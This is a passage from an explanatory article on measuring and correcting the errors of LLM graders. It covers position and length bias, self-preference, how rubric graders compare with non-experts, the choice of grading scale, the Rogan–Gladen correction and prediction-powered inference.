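A grader that always picks the first answer has perfect repeatability, because it gives the same verdicts each time the test is run, but those verdicts are worthless. Norman and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in two graders. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability in the study, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it favoured one position about 69% of the time, when an unbiased grader would choose each position equally often. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and favoured one position about 62% of the time.

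The test for position bias runs the grader on each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. It measures how far the first position's share of wins is from 50%, and the flip rate, which is the share of pairs where the verdict changes with the order.

A grader can look fine on the first count and bad on the second. MiniMax M2.7 chose the two positions almost equally often, within 2 points of 50%, but its verdict changed on 18% of the MT-Bench pairs. It leaned towards the first answer on some pairs and the second on others, and the leanings cancelled out. (Some of these flips may be plain inconsistency, since its repeatability was only 0.89.)

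Flips are more common on hard pairs. GPT-4o mini's flip rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 4% or below on both. Where flips are common, a developer can run every pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice, which doubles the cost. Grading each response separately, as DeShong and colleagues did, avoids position effects.

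### Length and self-preference

Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality. It has been a common concern since Zheng and colleagues drew attention to it, along with position bias, in 2023. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 graders. They conclude that length matters much less than it did, at least with their prompt.

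These figures are surprisingly low. If longer answers were even slightly better on average, a perfect grader's verdicts would correlate somewhat with length. A correlation near zero could also hide a bias toward length if the longer answers happened to be worse. A more direct test would be to pad an answer with text that adds nothing and check whether the verdict changes.

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour its own responses or those of related models. The 21-grader study didn't measure it. DeShong and colleagues compared how strongly each grader preferred one of two small models with how strongly an unrelated grader did, and found no clear case of self-preference. But no expert had marked the responses, so the test couldn't detect a bias that the graders shared.

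A test for self-preference has to compare how often a grader accepts its own bad answers with how often it accepts other models' bad answers, because a high score for its own work may be deserved. Krumdick and colleagues found that their graders accepted their own bad answers more often, especially without a human-written reference. In the fire-safety benchmark, GPT-4o graded its own answers too strictly, accepting 62% when people accepted 72%. Any self-preference it had was smaller than its general strictness, at least with an official answer to compare against.

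### Rubric graders against non-experts

Sometimes the realistic alternative to a grader is not an expert but whoever is available. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, compared graders with expert marks on four tasks: school essays, written biology answers, attempts by AI agents to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. They measured the average distance between the grader's score and the experts', as a percentage of the scale. For GPT-4.1 the errors were:

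| Prompt | Essays | Biology | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric in one prompt | 13.4% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.1% | 12.9% | 13.3% | 43.6% |
| Rubric split into weighted criteria | 13.6% | not tested | not tested | 23.5% |
| A separate call for each listed item | not tested | 14.4% | 8.6% | not tested |
| Automatically optimised prompt | 20.2% | 12.2% | 18.8% | 46.9% |

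The plain rubric was best or nearly best on every task. More elaborate prompts sometimes did very badly, perhaps because the researchers had tuned some of them on synthetic examples that didn't resemble the real ones. Weaker models were an exception. On the biology answers, asking about one item at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%.

The report's headline figure is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus, an older model. Both are weaker models that also used a single rubric, so the figure shows that better models grade better. The evidence for simple prompts is in the table above.

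The human comparison was small. Three administrative assistants each marked 47 essays, and three research assistants with little training in biology each marked all 48 biology answers. GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than the non-experts' on essays, which was statistically significant, and 1.5 points lower on biology, which was not. Without an adjustment for differences between individual graders, the biology gap was 5.3 points. The researchers calculated that the study could reliably detect only differences of about 3.5 points or more on essays and 8 points or more on biology. With three people per task, the results support little more than the conclusion that GPT-4.1 was roughly as good as these non-experts.

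The cost difference is clear even in a small sample. Each person took about five hours to mark 47 essays, at a cost of $300. GPT-4.1 took 10 seconds and cost 19 cents, about 1,500 times less. At typical crowd-work rates, a person would still have cost around 400 times as much as GPT-4.1. These figures exclude the cost of the expert marks used to check GPT-4.1's marking, which could easily be the main expense for a new task.

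### The choice of scale

A rubric also needs a scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores are identical and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one judge is consistently more generous. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

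The 0–5 scale did best on four of the six benchmarks, but each benchmark contributed only 25 items, and the differences between scales are small. The 0–5 scale seems a reasonable default, though a developer who already has a well-tested 0–100 prompt has little reason to change it.

The task mattered far more than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement between people and models was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but 0.517 for judging chatbot answers from MT-Bench. On summaries, reliability was 0.930 for the panel of twelve people and only 0.573 for the panel of six models. Pooling all six benchmarks hid this gap, giving reliabilities of 0.957 for people and 0.944 for models.

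The average error can be misleading in a similar way. If people give nearly every answer a 4, a grader that always gives a 4 will have a tiny error but can't tell answers apart. On MT-Bench the average error was only 8.5% of the scale, lower than the 10.2% on the sentence task, where agreement was much higher. The RAND study reports only average error. In its DNA task, four models with the optimised prompt all had an error of exactly 18.8%, probably because they gave every attempt the same score.

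### Correcting a score with known error rates

If a grader is wrong in a predictable way, its average score can be corrected. The correction needs two rates. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. For the fire-safety grader, they are

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{61.2}{61.2 + 10.8} = 0.850, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{27.1}{27.1 + 0.9} \approx 0.968$$

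Let $t$ be the true share of correct answers and $o$ the share that the grader accepts. The formula for the expected reward in training applies here too, with sensitivity as $s$ and $1 - \text{specificity}$ as $f$:

$$o = (1 - \text{specificity}) + (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)\,t$$

Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{o + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

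With the observed 62.1%, the formula returns 72.0%, as it must, because the rates came from the same answers. The useful case is a new system that nobody has marked. If the grader accepts 50% of its answers, the estimate is

$$t = \frac{0.500 + 0.968 - 1}{0.850 + 0.968 - 1} \approx 0.57$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for model graders. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

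The two rates are estimates, so the interval around the corrected score should include their uncertainty. Suppose the rates came from 200 answers marked by people, and the new system gave 1,000 answers. Without the correction, the 95% interval would be about 47% to 53%, which excludes the corrected estimate of 57%. With the correction, the interval is about 51% to 63%. It is wider mainly because only 200 answers were marked by people, so grading another 10,000 by machine would narrow it very little.

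The formula is unreliable when the thing being counted is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. Such a grader would label about 3.2% of pairs similar even if none were. The formula would correct a measured rate of 10% to about 8%, but it would turn a measured rate of 2% into a negative number.

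Correction also fixes only the average score. The fire-safety grader would still give the wrong verdict on nearly 12% of individual answers, which matters to anyone who acts on one of them.

### When the error rates change

The estimate of 57% assumes that the grader makes each kind of mistake at the same rate on the new system's answers, which may not hold. Chae and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to reject correct answers that gave more detail than a short official answer, so it would probably reject more correct answers from a wordier system. If that lowered sensitivity to 0.75, an observed rate of 50% would mean a true rate of 65%.

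Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the assumption on MMLU-Pro questions. He measured the denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The table gives it for two graders and two tested models:

| Subject | Grader | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
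|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both graders were far worse at judging one model's answers than the other's. A made-up example with the same values of J as the last row shows what can follow:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 70% |
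| Grader's sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Grader's specificity | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Share the grader accepts | 66% | 74% |
| Corrected with B's error rates | 55% | 70% |

System A is 10 points better than system B, but the grader scores it 8 points lower. Correcting both scores with the grader's error rates measured on B widens that gap to 15 points. Fiedler found a similar reversal in real data, where the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

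A low J magnifies other errors, because the correction formula divides by J. A one-point error in the observed score becomes a 1.2-point error in the corrected score when J is 0.82, and a 5.6-point error when J is 0.18.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing error rates between them. This uses some of the labels that sharing was supposed to save. An interval for the difference in J between models that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing, since a small sample will nearly always produce such an interval.

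### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference avoids the assumption about error rates by using some human labels from the system under test. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any field in which measurements are expensive and a model can predict them cheaply, such as astronomy or the study of proteins. For a grader, it works like this:

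1. The grader marks all of the system's answers.
2. People mark a random sample of them.
3. The average human mark on the sample is the starting estimate.
4. The grader's verdicts show whether the sample was unusually easy or hard, and the estimate moves accordingly.

As a formula,

$$\hat{t} = \bar{Z} + \lambda\,(\bar{g}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{g}_{\text{sample}})$$

where $\bar{Z}$ is the share of the sample that people accept, $\bar{g}_{\text{sample}}$ and $\bar{g}_{\text{rest}}$ are the shares that the grader accepts in the sample and among the other answers, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the grader.

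Suppose people accept 60% of 200 sampled answers. The grader accepts 52% of the same 200 and 50% of 10,000 others. Since it accepts a smaller share of the others, the sample was probably a little easier than average. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 60 + (50 − 52) = 58%. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it is 59%. With $\lambda = 0$, the grader's scores have no effect and the estimate stays at 60%.

Even a badly biased grader need not bias the result. If it is too strict, it is too strict on both groups, and the error cancels in the subtraction. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that this holds for any fixed $\lambda$. But it requires people to mark a random sample. If they choose answers that look interesting, the two groups differ and the errors no longer cancel.

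*PPI++* (2023) chooses $\lambda$ automatically. A useless grader gets a weight near zero, so it does no harm in large samples. In Fiedler's simulations, this method's intervals contained the true difference between two models about as often as they should, even when the grader was poor or treated the models differently. However, the method needs separate human labels for every system, while the Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse old ones if the error rates are stable.

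### How many labels a grader can save

With the best $\lambda$ and plenty of machine verdicts, the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls to a fraction $1 - \rho^2$ of the original, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ones. For the fire-safety grader, $\rho$ is about 0.76 and the fraction is 0.43, so people could mark 430 answers and get an estimate as precise as 1,000 human labels would give without the grader.

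A grader that agrees with people 88% of the time saves a little over half of the work. That is useful, but far less than the thousandfold savings you would expect from comparing prices.

The savings are smaller when the grader is no better than the model it grades. Suppose the model answers a share $t$ of the questions correctly, with $t$ above one half, and the grader's verdicts are right no more often than that. The most informative way for such a grader to err is to reject some correct answers and never accept a wrong one. Even then, if its verdicts are better than chance, working out the correlation gives

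$$1 - \rho^2 \ge \frac{1}{2t}$$

People would still have to provide at least 69% of the labels for a model that is right 72% of the time, and at least 56% for one that is right 90% of the time. This minimum approaches one half as the model's accuracy approaches 100%, but never goes below it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that, under this condition, no method of correcting the grader's bias can save more than half of the labels.

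The condition is likely to hold when developers test a new model that is better than every available grader. It didn't hold in the fire-safety benchmark, even though GPT-4o was grading its own answers. Its answers were right 72% of the time and its verdicts 88% of the time, because it had the National Fire Agency's official answers only when it was grading.
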